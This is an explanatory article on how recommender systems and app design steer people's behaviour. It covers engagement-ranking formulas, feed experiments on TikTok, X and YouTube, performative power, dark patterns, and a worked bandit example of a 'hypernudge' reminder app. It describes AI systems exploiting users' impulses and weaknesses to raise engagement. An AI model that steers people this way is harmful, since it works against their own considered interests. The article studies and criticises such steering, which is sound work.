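# Behavioural steering by AI systems, and how it differs from manipulation

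## What is behavioural steering by AI systems?

Behavioural steering by an AI system is a systematic change in what people do that results from how the system selects, orders, frames or times what it presents to them, whether or not anyone intended the change. Video feeds, shopping sites, news apps, fitness trackers and chatbots can all have this effect. Computer scientists, behavioural economists, philosophers and lawyers study it, and much of their debate is about how it relates to manipulation, which is a narrower concept.

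The short-video app TikTok is one example. Its software picks each video based on what the viewer has watched or skipped before, and the next one starts by itself, so someone who opens the app in bed at eleven for a few minutes can still be watching at half past twelve. Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan (2026), in *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, tracked nearly 7,000 American Android users, who had agreed to share their phone activity, from before they adopted TikTok to after. Heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, even though they spent less time on other social media and on games. The rise was largest late at night. The Foster School of Business, in *We’ve Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There’s Proof*, reports that TikTok use spiked between 9 p.m. and 1 a.m., and that heavy users went to bed about 12 minutes later each night. They also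 got up later, but not by enough to make up for it, and lost about 35 minutes of sleep a week.

These figures need some care. The researchers inferred sleep from the longest stretch each day in which the phone's screen stayed off. "Heavy" means more than 30 minutes a day on TikTok after adopting it, which covers roughly the top tenth of adopters, and light users showed no effect at all. So the 221 minutes describe people on whom the app took hold, and not what would happen to a person picked at random. The study also compares having the whole app with not having it. Short clips, autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised ranking arrive together, and nobody can read off from the result how much of the late night is due to the ranking. (Heavy Netflix adoption had no measurable effect on sleep, which suggests that video alone is not the explanation.)

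Still, the case fits the definition, because the way an app arranges what people see changes what they do, in the same direction night after night. Steering in this sense is not necessarily bad. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that prompts a person to stand up. The prompt may well serve the person if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same prompt may be exploitative if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules.

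### A program whose reward depends on the user

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, offer an explanation of why software would steer people. They define an "intelligent software agent" as any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, acting on that model to reach a goal, and updating the model as results come in. They focus on cases where the environment includes a human.

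The agent and the user interact in a loop. The agent takes an action, such as recommending a video or showing products in a certain order at a certain moment. The user's response reveals something about the user and determines the agent's reward. The agent then adjusts its model and acts again.

Burr and colleagues describe the agent's choice with the standard formula of decision theory. For each action *a* open to it in the current state *s*, the agent works out an expected utility:

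EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

The sum covers every state *s′* that might follow. P is the agent's estimate of how likely that state is, given the action, and U is the state's utility, which here is just a score that the designers have set the program to raise. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a feed scores 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and its model gives a cookery lesson a 10 per cent chance of a click and a street fight 30 per cent. The expected scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the feed shows the fight, and the calculation does not include whether the viewer will be glad of it afterwards.

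Since the score depends on what the user does, the agent can raise it by influencing the user's behaviour. The agent "gains" by steering only in this sense, and it does not need to want to influence anyone. It does not even need to calculate how its actions will affect the user, since many learning systems pick up rules of thumb that link a situation directly to an expected reward.

The paper's running example is the recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly. Its reward is usually some measure of how much people use a service, known as engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, likes or return visits. Burr and colleagues point out that the same recommender can be described as maximising relevance for the user or as maximising the click rate, and that the technical literature often treats these as the same thing. They can differ.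 A search engine has done well when the user finds the right link and leaves, whereas the recommenders in social networks do not seem to aim for short visits. The recommender and the user are cooperating when whatever raises the recommender's score also serves the user's interests. To the extent that the score and those interests diverge, there is an element of competition, in which the recommender can draw on data about a great many other users.

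### Trading, nudging, coercion and deception

The user in this model also weighs options by how likely and how valuable their outcomes are, but with limited time, attention and information. This lets Burr and colleagues sort the kinds of influence by which part of the user's decision the agent affects.

An agent coerces people by withholding options or attaching conditions to them, as when a website requires people to watch a promotional video or hand over personal data before they can enter. Some cases are hard to classify. Competition regulators investigating Facebook, for example, considered whether the company was using people's fear of social isolation to extort agreement to its data terms, or whether these were ordinary terms that anyone was free to reject.

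Deception leaves the user's options unchanged but gives the user false beliefs about them. Clickbait, for example, misleads readers about what they will get, so they click for a reason that would be good if the headline were accurate.

Burr and colleagues call everything that remains persuasion and divide it into *trading* and *nudging*. In trading, the agent offers something that should raise the user's utility along with its own. For example, a hotel site asks whether location or price matters more and then lists suitable hotels first. The user does benefit, but only as a means to the agent's own ends, since the agent models what the user values without adopting it as a goal. In nudging, the agent uses the mental shortcuts that people rely on when they cannot examine every option, for instance by attaching an emotional association to an item or showing what other people chose. It describes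 the items truthfully and does not change the financial incentives. Nudging can leave the user better or worse off. A fitness tracker that reminds its wearer of a bedtime she set herself is nudging, and so is a shop that draws her attention to the product it would rather sell.

The terms "nudge" and "choice architecture" come from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein also observed that some choice architecture is unavoidable, because something has to come first on any list. A ranked feed is almost entirely choice architecture, so a recommender will always nudge users in some direction.

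"Persuasion" has different meanings in different papers. Burr and colleagues use it as a leftover category, which includes influences that give the user no reason for anything, such as an item's place in a list. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about language models, uses it in a sense closer to ordinary usage. There, persuasion seeks to influence attitudes or behaviour, and can do so through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. This second sense is more useful for discussing chatbots that argue.

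The account so far treats the user as fixed, but people also learn from the interaction. Burr and colleagues call the more lasting changes that result "second-order effects". Some are changes in belief. For example, a reader whose feed carries one opinion all day may come to think it is the consensus. Others are changes in what the person values, or preference shifts. The main example Burr and colleagues give is compulsive use of social media, though in 2018 they judged the evidence on this too thin to be conclusive.

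In this scheme, whether a recommendation is a trade or a nudge depends on facts about the user that the agent cannot observe. The agent records that a person clicked, but not why. The same ranking code can therefore produce a trade with a viewer who wanted an hour of comedy and exploit a weakness in another who wanted to go to sleep.

### What people do and what they want

Recommenders mostly infer people's preferences from their behaviour, an approach backed by a respectable tradition in economics that treats choices as revealing preferences. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment that shows the problem with this inference. Researchers collected the most-clicked "Top Stories" from several news outlets, including the BBC, and trained a model to tell popular articles from unpopular ones by headline and short description. They then used the model of the BBC's audience to score 33 British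 and American outlets. It ranked the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* above the BBC, even though these readers had chosen to visit the BBC. The model used only what readers see before clicking, so, like a feed that learns from clicks, it measured the appeal of headlines rather than satisfaction with a newspaper.

The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, describes an experiment on social media use in which researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Using it was voluntary and unpaid, yet 89 per cent did so. The group's app use fell and stayed lower than the control group's, and participants were willing to pay to keep the tool afterwards. Setting a limit is also behaviour, so the experiment seems only to compare one choice with another, and nobody should treat the limit as a person's one true preference. But the experiment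 still shows that time spent on an app is a poor record of how much time people want to spend there.

### Where direct manipulation fits

Direct manipulation is influence aimed at a person's decision that works by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their reasoning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation similarly, as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly by exploiting people's decision-making vulnerabilities. The provisional definition here doesn't require the influence to be covert, because people commonly count guilt trips and nagging as manipulation even though they are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The exact boundary is disputed, and the encyclopedia reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

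The taxonomy of Burr and colleagues does not include manipulation as a category. Under the provisional definition, manipulation would include what they call deception and some of what they call nudging, though it is unclear how much.

Authors also differ on how steering and manipulation relate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* refers to "unacceptable forms of behavioral steering", which makes steering the general term and manipulation one means of doing it. Writers on nudges tend to contrast the two. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) is about steering shoppers and travellers towards greener options while leaving the decision to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of nudging go further and argue that deliberately pointing people towards an option is not manipulative, because it is often impossible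 to present a choice without pointing them towards one.

The broad usage is better because it treats steering as an effect on behaviour, which experimenters can measure without first settling an ethical question. Direct manipulation then refers to one group of methods, and it counts as steering when it regularly succeeds. A travel app that lists trains above flights and explains why is also steering its users, without deceiving them.

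### Three degrees of intention

Steering can be a designer's choice, a behaviour that a system learned because it was rewarded, or a side effect that nobody sought or rewarded. TikTok has examples of each.

TikTok's bedtime features are *chosen* steering, because someone picked the behaviour to encourage and the means of encouraging it. Well+Good reports that TikTok automatically interrupts the feed with a "wind down" exercise if a user under 18 is on the app after 10 p.m. Dataconomy's *TikTok now rewards teenagers for logging off at night* (2025) describes badges for users who keep to their time limits, including a "sleep hours" mission.

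The feed's ranking is *learned* steering. Engineers specify what counts as success, and the system finds by trial which videos achieve it, so no employee has to write a rule for which clip a certain viewer gets and when. The neuroscientist Ben Rein, speaking to the broadcaster DW, called a typical TikTok feed "a system running thousands of tiny experiments on you". His description is not a research finding, but it matches the loop that Burr and colleagues set out. The engineers intended the reward but may never have thought of the particular habits it produces.

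One *side effect* is that the heavy users got up later in the morning. Their midnight viewing counts as engagement, but getting up late does not, and presumably nobody at the company wanted it. TikTok's break reminders and daily limits are a less clear example. Their stated aim was to reduce time online, but Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan found that they may lead some people to spend more, as the University of Mississippi reported in *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025). The company benefits from the extra viewing, though, so a suspicious reader might not call it a side effect.

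Steering can also move from one degree to another. If a designer measures a learned habit or a side effect and decides to leave it alone, it becomes at least partly chosen. A phone log can show that a user stayed up late but not whose decision that was, so finding out requires evidence from inside the company.

Researchers disagree about whether unintended steering can be manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns social robots, uses the phrase "unintentional manipulation" for influence that builds up as a robot's model of the user and the user's reactions shape each other. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) excludes purely accidental influence, but it would count a recommender's "watch next video" prompt as manipulation if the prompt's function is to get people to watch rather than to show them a reason to watch.

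## How do recommender systems change what people see and do?

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look at, and its recommender reduces this to a single screen in several steps. Brown (2026) describes these steps in *Recommended Selves*, following an earlier account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. First, software removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Next, in candidate selection, a fast filter picks out roughly 500 items that might interest the user. The filter has to be fast because the largest catalogues contain hundreds of millions of items. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that no single ranking model can evaluate all of them for every request.

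A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, based on how similar people responded to similar posts and, most of all, on the user's own past behaviour. Platforms differ in what they predict. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

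The system then combines these predictions into one score per item. Brown reproduces a simplified version of such a formula:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr means "probability of", and dwell time is how long the user spends on the item. In an invented example, a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 5 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, and would look at it for 0.2 minutes. The photo scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.35. The same user has a 10 per cent chance of liking an angry post about a politician, a 15 per cent chance of commenting on it and an 8 per cent chance of sharing it, and would read it for 0.5 minutes. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the post is low-quality news. It scores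 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.80 + 2.00 − 0.70 = 2.65. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo.

No platform ranks content purely by engagement. Ranking formulas also include penalties, such as one for clickbait, and company staff have to decide how heavy these are and how many likes a share counts for.

A last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for example by breaking up a run of posts from the same account. The app then shows the list and records what the user does, and these records become training data for the next version of the model. Each version therefore learns mostly from reactions to items that earlier versions selected, with little evidence about how users would have reacted to other items.

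### Why long sessions are ambiguous

Recommender systems rely on behaviour as a guide to what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this guide can fail even for a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

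Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who meet a stream of items one at a time. Four quantities describe what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, which she gives up with each item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her interest continues.
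- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item, whatever the reflective self would prefer. The authors call this the content's "moreishness".

A session therefore has two phases. In the first she is getting something out of the feed, and in the second she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook her. If she uses the platform at all, the expected number of items in a session is

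1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and her expected net benefit is

(*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the first phase and the second covers the overrun. The overrun lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. The reflective self foresees this when deciding whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The table works this through for *v̄* = 2 and *W* = 1, with example values for the other two quantities.

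| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Much more moreish content | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth, because engagement appears to double in both. In one, the user gains twice as much as before, while in the other she gains nothing. The last row matches a familiar kind of user, who spends hours on an app and then deletes it. The platform's charts show her engagement rising steadily until she suddenly quits.

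Kleinberg and colleagues allow that moreish content can benefit users. In another of their examples, items become more valuable as they become more moreish. Engagement and benefit both rise up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while benefit falls. A designer would need to know which side of that point the feed is on, and can't tell from session length alone.

The model has a philosophical weakness: it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and disapproves of it the next morning might reasonably object. The model also assumes that all items come from the same distribution and the feed does not adapt during a session. But the central result, that the same behaviour can go with very different benefits, only requires that people sometimes continue past the point where they would like to stop.

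YouTube's history shows why changing the metric may not help much. Around 2011–2012 the company switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations, both of which may be true. One is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that viewers had found something worth seeing. The other is that longer sessions carried more advertising. In the model of the divided user, watch time is session length, so it protects against misleading titles better than clicks do but does nothing about moreishness.

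### What engagement ranking puts on the screen

Milli and colleagues tested the gap between engagement and stated preference on real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The chronological set provides a baseline because people choose whom to follow. If a user follows angry accounts, some of the anger in her feed comes from her own choices, and the ranking is responsible only for any anger beyond what the chronological set contains.

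The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17 SD). The SD is a unit based on how much ratings normally vary, and a difference of 0.2 SD conventionally counts as small and 0.5 SD as medium. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

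For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the ranked set overall, by 0.06 SD, but preferred the chronological set for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so the ranking seems to increase use by showing political content that people say they would rather not see. This may not apply to the whole feed, since participants preferred the ranked tweets overall.

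The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking roughly twenty tweets per person and keeping the ten that person rated highest. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The share of tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed. However, the pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had already picked half of it. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from the other side.

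In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) annotated the values expressed by posts in the X feeds of 715 American users. They trace the mismatch between the feed and people's stated values to tensions in what people engage with, which fits the picture of a divided user. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with "sock puppets", accounts they controlled and seeded with either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks they collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found systematic, asymmetric differences in the partisan content that the two kinds of account received. Because the accounts did not belong to real users, the audits could not measure whether this exposure changed anyone's opinions.

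### Whether it changes minds

For some years the best evidence suggested that changing how feeds are ranked has little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over a period of up to three months.

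Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, noticed that this experiment only tested what happens when someone switches the algorithm off. If a ranked feed has lasting effects, they may persist after long-time users switch to the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose either feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

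Switching the algorithm on changed opinions about current issues. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 41 and 33 per cent. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, and engagement rose by 0.14 SD. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. That half of the experiment was three times as large and its estimate for the combined index was close to zero, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

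The content of the feeds may explain why opinions moved to the right. Some participants installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each type of feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common, liberal posts about 3 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less common. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after going back to a chronological feed.

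This mechanism is plausible but may not fully explain the persistence. Only about a tenth of the participants who had started on the algorithmic feed followed any conservative account, so follows can explain the persistence only if the lasting effect is concentrated in a fairly small group. The two halves of the experiment also contain different people, and those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could account for some of the difference. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform during one summer.

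#### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once, including how much entertainment it contains. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed as it loaded. A language model scored the political posts on eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of a typical feed.

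The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it. In one arm, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In the other arm, it added about 11 flagged posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. After a week with fewer hostile posts they were 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and after a week with more they were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. The comparison could mislead, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the shift lasted a month. The estimates are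 also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence is strengthened by the two arms moving in opposite directions by similar amounts.

The effects on emotions seem to have been shorter-lived. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported being about 5 points angrier, but neither difference was significant in the survey afterwards. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly, so a platform that tracked only engagement could have run the same experiment and missed its effects. Most participants (74 per cent) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

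#### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a null result in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a site they built to resemble YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more from menus of four recommendations. On the "slanted" version of the site, three of the four recommendations took the same political side as the video the person had just watched. On the "balanced" version, two did.

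The menus changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the slanted version lowered the liberal share of chosen videos by 12 percentage points, about what random picking would produce. Among liberals, it raised that share by 6 points. In some groups the slant also changed how long people stayed by 5 to 7 minutes, compared with an average stay of 23 minutes. But opinions on the two policies barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were two shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05, in one of the minimum-wage experiments.

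The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme material. The researchers had found no such escalation in YouTube's actual recommendations, where extreme videos led, if anything, to slightly milder ones. They therefore assembled escalating sequences by hand and assigned people to watch them. These sequences had no substantial effect on attitudes either.

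This is good evidence against the claim that a session on YouTube radicalises people in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about ranking in general, because the two versions of the site gave people similar experiences. Each person made at most four choices, so a shift of 12 points comes to about half a video per person. The researchers created a larger contrast by starting some moderates on a liberal video and others on a conservative one. The two groups' opinions afterwards differed by two or three times the smallest effect that the experiments could detect. Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility that exposure over months, or among small vulnerable groups, could have larger effects.

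### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when exposure, behaviour and belief are considered separately. Wherever researchers compared feeds, ranking changed what people saw, often by a lot. Effects on behaviour are usually detectable but smaller, and they depend on the behaviour. People watch what the system offers them and stay longer on a ranked feed, but moving hostile posts up or down had no measurable effect on how much people used X. The studies conflict on belief, probably partly because their designs differ in several ways.

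One explanation, suggested by the University of St.Gallen in its summary of the X experiment, is that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. Most people have held their party loyalty for years, but many had presumably given little thought to the Trump investigations before that summer. This can't be the full explanation, because the reranking experiment changed how people felt about the opposing party within a week, while the X experiment failed to do so in seven weeks. This is probably because the reranking was much more concentrated. It removed nearly all of the posts most likely to cause hostility, while switching to X's algorithm changed the mix of political posts by a few percentage points and added a good deal of entertainment.

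The timing of the question also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their political opponents straight after each tweet, and found that engagement ranking made those feelings more negative. The seven-week X experiment measured affective polarisation at the end and found no change. Both results can be right if the reaction to a tweet fades. In that case, multiplying the effect of one tweet by the thousands a person reads in a year would overstate the total effect.

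These experiments change the feed for a few thousand people, so none of them can detect what happens when everyone's feed changes together. If ranking rewards angry posts, people who want an audience will write more of them, and these will also turn up in the chronological feeds that serve as the comparison. Milli and colleagues think this change in what people write could make the long-term effect on Twitter content larger than the one they measured, though they note that other research has failed to find lasting changes in belief.

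### Measuring the power to steer

Each of these experiments estimates the effect of one particular change. A regulator might want to know something more general, namely how much a firm *could* change what people do if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this:

P = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

*U* is the group of people, and |*U*| is their number. *F* is the set of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm, and *f* is one of them. For each person *u*, z(u) is some current fact about her, such as her weekly hours of political video, and z_f(u) is the same fact if the firm makes change *f*. "Dist" is the distance between the two, E is the expected value, and the sum covers everyone in the group. "Sup" (supremum) is the largest average effect of any change in *F*. Performative power is thus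 the furthest that the firm could move people, on average, with any one of these changes.

Performative power differs from an ordinary average effect because it measures how far each user's behaviour moves, regardless of direction. Suppose a new ranking causes half of the users to watch an hour more each week and the other half an hour less. The average change is zero, but the average distance is one hour, so the firm's performative power is at least one hour. Distance is more useful for studying a personalised system, which may well push different people in different directions.

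The measured effect of any single change gives a lower bound on performative power, so researchers don't have to test every possible change, which would be impossible. In the X experiment, among users who began on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 percentage points. If z(u) is 1 for a person with that view and 0 for anyone else, X's performative power over this opinion in this group was at least 0.074. Performative power depends on which fact about people z(u) measures, so a firm can have a great deal of power over what its users click on and very little over how they vote.

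Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate two ways in which a firm can improve its results. In *learning*, it takes people as they are and fits its model to their past behaviour. In *steering*, it chooses a model partly for how people will change in response. Suppose the firm wants to keep its prediction error low. Write R(φ, θ) for the error of a new model θ on people whose behaviour has formed under the old model φ. The error that the firm actually gets after launching θ is

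R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term on the right is what the firm can reduce by learning from its existing data. The bracketed term comes from people changing once the new model is in use. A video platform could reduce its total error by learning what viewers like, or by making them more predictable, for instance with repetitive or addictive recommendations. The same distinction applies if the firm maximises watch time instead of accuracy. A firm can steer people just by running randomised tests of new versions and keeping the ones that perform best, since the results already include people's reactions.

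"Performative Power" proves that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering, provided that small changes in people's behaviour cause only small changes in the firm's prediction error. A firm with almost no performative power does nearly as well by learning alone. The paper compares such a firm to a small seller in a competitive market, who has to accept the market price. In its theoretical model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most performative power, and competition between just two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. Real social networks are far from interchangeable, because people's friends and followers do not move with them.

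The definition also applies to systems other than feeds. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies it to a service that forecasts traffic, where the question is how far the service can alter traffic patterns by changing its published forecasts. For ranked lists, Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating how much more likely people are to choose an item when it is placed higher. That estimate shows how much consumption a platform could redirect by reordering the list. Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and Gabriele Carovano later did this for web search. Their browser extension moved results down the page at random, and the resulting loss of clicks gave a lower bound on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by reordering its results.

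## How do defaults, interface design and personalised nudges steer choices?

The order of a list is one part of choice architecture. An app's designers also decide what happens if a person does nothing, how many taps each option takes, whether a session has a natural end and when the phone buzzes. Most of these techniques are older than machine learning.

### What each feature does to a decision

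A default is the outcome people get by doing nothing. It can steer choices because changing it takes effort, many people read a pre-selected option as a recommendation, and giving up something they already have can feel like a loss. If an app shares location data unless the user switches sharing off, everyone who never opens the settings menu shares their location, including people who would have refused if asked. Even researchers who doubt that most nudges work tend to accept that defaults do.

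Autoplay makes watching another episode the default, so a viewer who wants to stop has to act before the countdown ends. Endless scroll removes a stopping point. When a page of ten results ends, having to press "next" gives the reader a small chance to notice the time, and an endless feed takes that chance away. Both features make people more likely to carry on after they have had enough, without making the content any better.

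Friction is the time and effort that an option takes. It can protect people, as when an email program prompts them to confirm that they want to send a message without the attachment, or trap them, as when a subscription takes one tap to start and a phone call to cancel. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) measured its effect on how people respond to cookie banners, the pop-ups that request permission to track a visitor. Their participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw. In the preliminary results, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner contained no dark patterns (designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit). The most effective dark pattern was hiding the other options behind an extra click. Purely visual changes had smaller effects.

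Notifications prompt decisions that users would not otherwise be making. Someone cooking dinner is not considering whether to open a language app until a reminder arrives. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, make it harder to say no. A user who misses a lesson on day 3 loses very little, but missing one on day 200 erases a record that took more than six months to build, even though the lesson itself is worth no more than before. A learner may welcome that pressure, but a streak usually rewards opening the app rather than learning the language.

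### The hypernudge

Each of these features can be identical for every user. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne does so for every diner. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that large-scale data analysis makes a different kind of nudging possible. She was writing about software that guides a person's decision rather than making it automatically. Such software finds correlations that nobody would otherwise notice, uses them to shape what a particular person sees when making a choice, and updates the arrangement as new data arrive. A hypernudge can consist entirely of ordinary nudges, in a combination that changes with each response.

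An invented language-learning app shows how little machinery this takes. The app can send one reminder a day, at 8:00, 13:00, 18:00 or 22:30, and records a success if the user opens it within ten minutes. For each user, the software follows four steps:

1. Over the first 20 days, send the reminder five times at each of the four times, in random order.
2. For each time, work out the share of reminders that led the user to open the app.
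3. From then on, use the time with the highest share on nine days out of ten, and a random time on the tenth.
4. After every reminder, update the share for that time and go back to step 3.

Computer scientists call this a bandit algorithm, because it resembles a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. After 20 days, one user's record might look like this:

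| Time of reminder | Sent | Opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 13:00 | 5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 18:00 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 22:30 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

This user will now get most of her reminders at 22:30. If she ignores the next six of them, the share for 22:30 falls to 4/11, or 0.36, and the software moves her reminders to 18:00. Another user, who works nights, might end up with reminders at 13:00.

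The app, like a feed that counts clicks, does not record whether she enjoys practising in bed or is just too tired by then to ignore her phone. If the company counted finished lessons instead, or asked users the next morning whether they were glad of the reminder, the same four steps could lead to a different reminder time.

The method makes mistakes when it has little data. If her true chance of opening a reminder is 50 per cent at 18:00 and 30 per cent at 22:30, then after five reminders at each time, 22:30 would still have more opens about one time in six, and the two would be tied about one time in five. The occasional random reminder lets the software correct these mistakes eventually, and a company with many users can start from what worked on similar people. The same method can also test the wording, the picture and the number on the app's icon.

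### How large are the effects?

Yeung considered hypernudges very powerful because they are personalised, constantly updated and hard to escape. But her argument is theoretical, and researchers dispute how large the effects of even ordinary nudges are.

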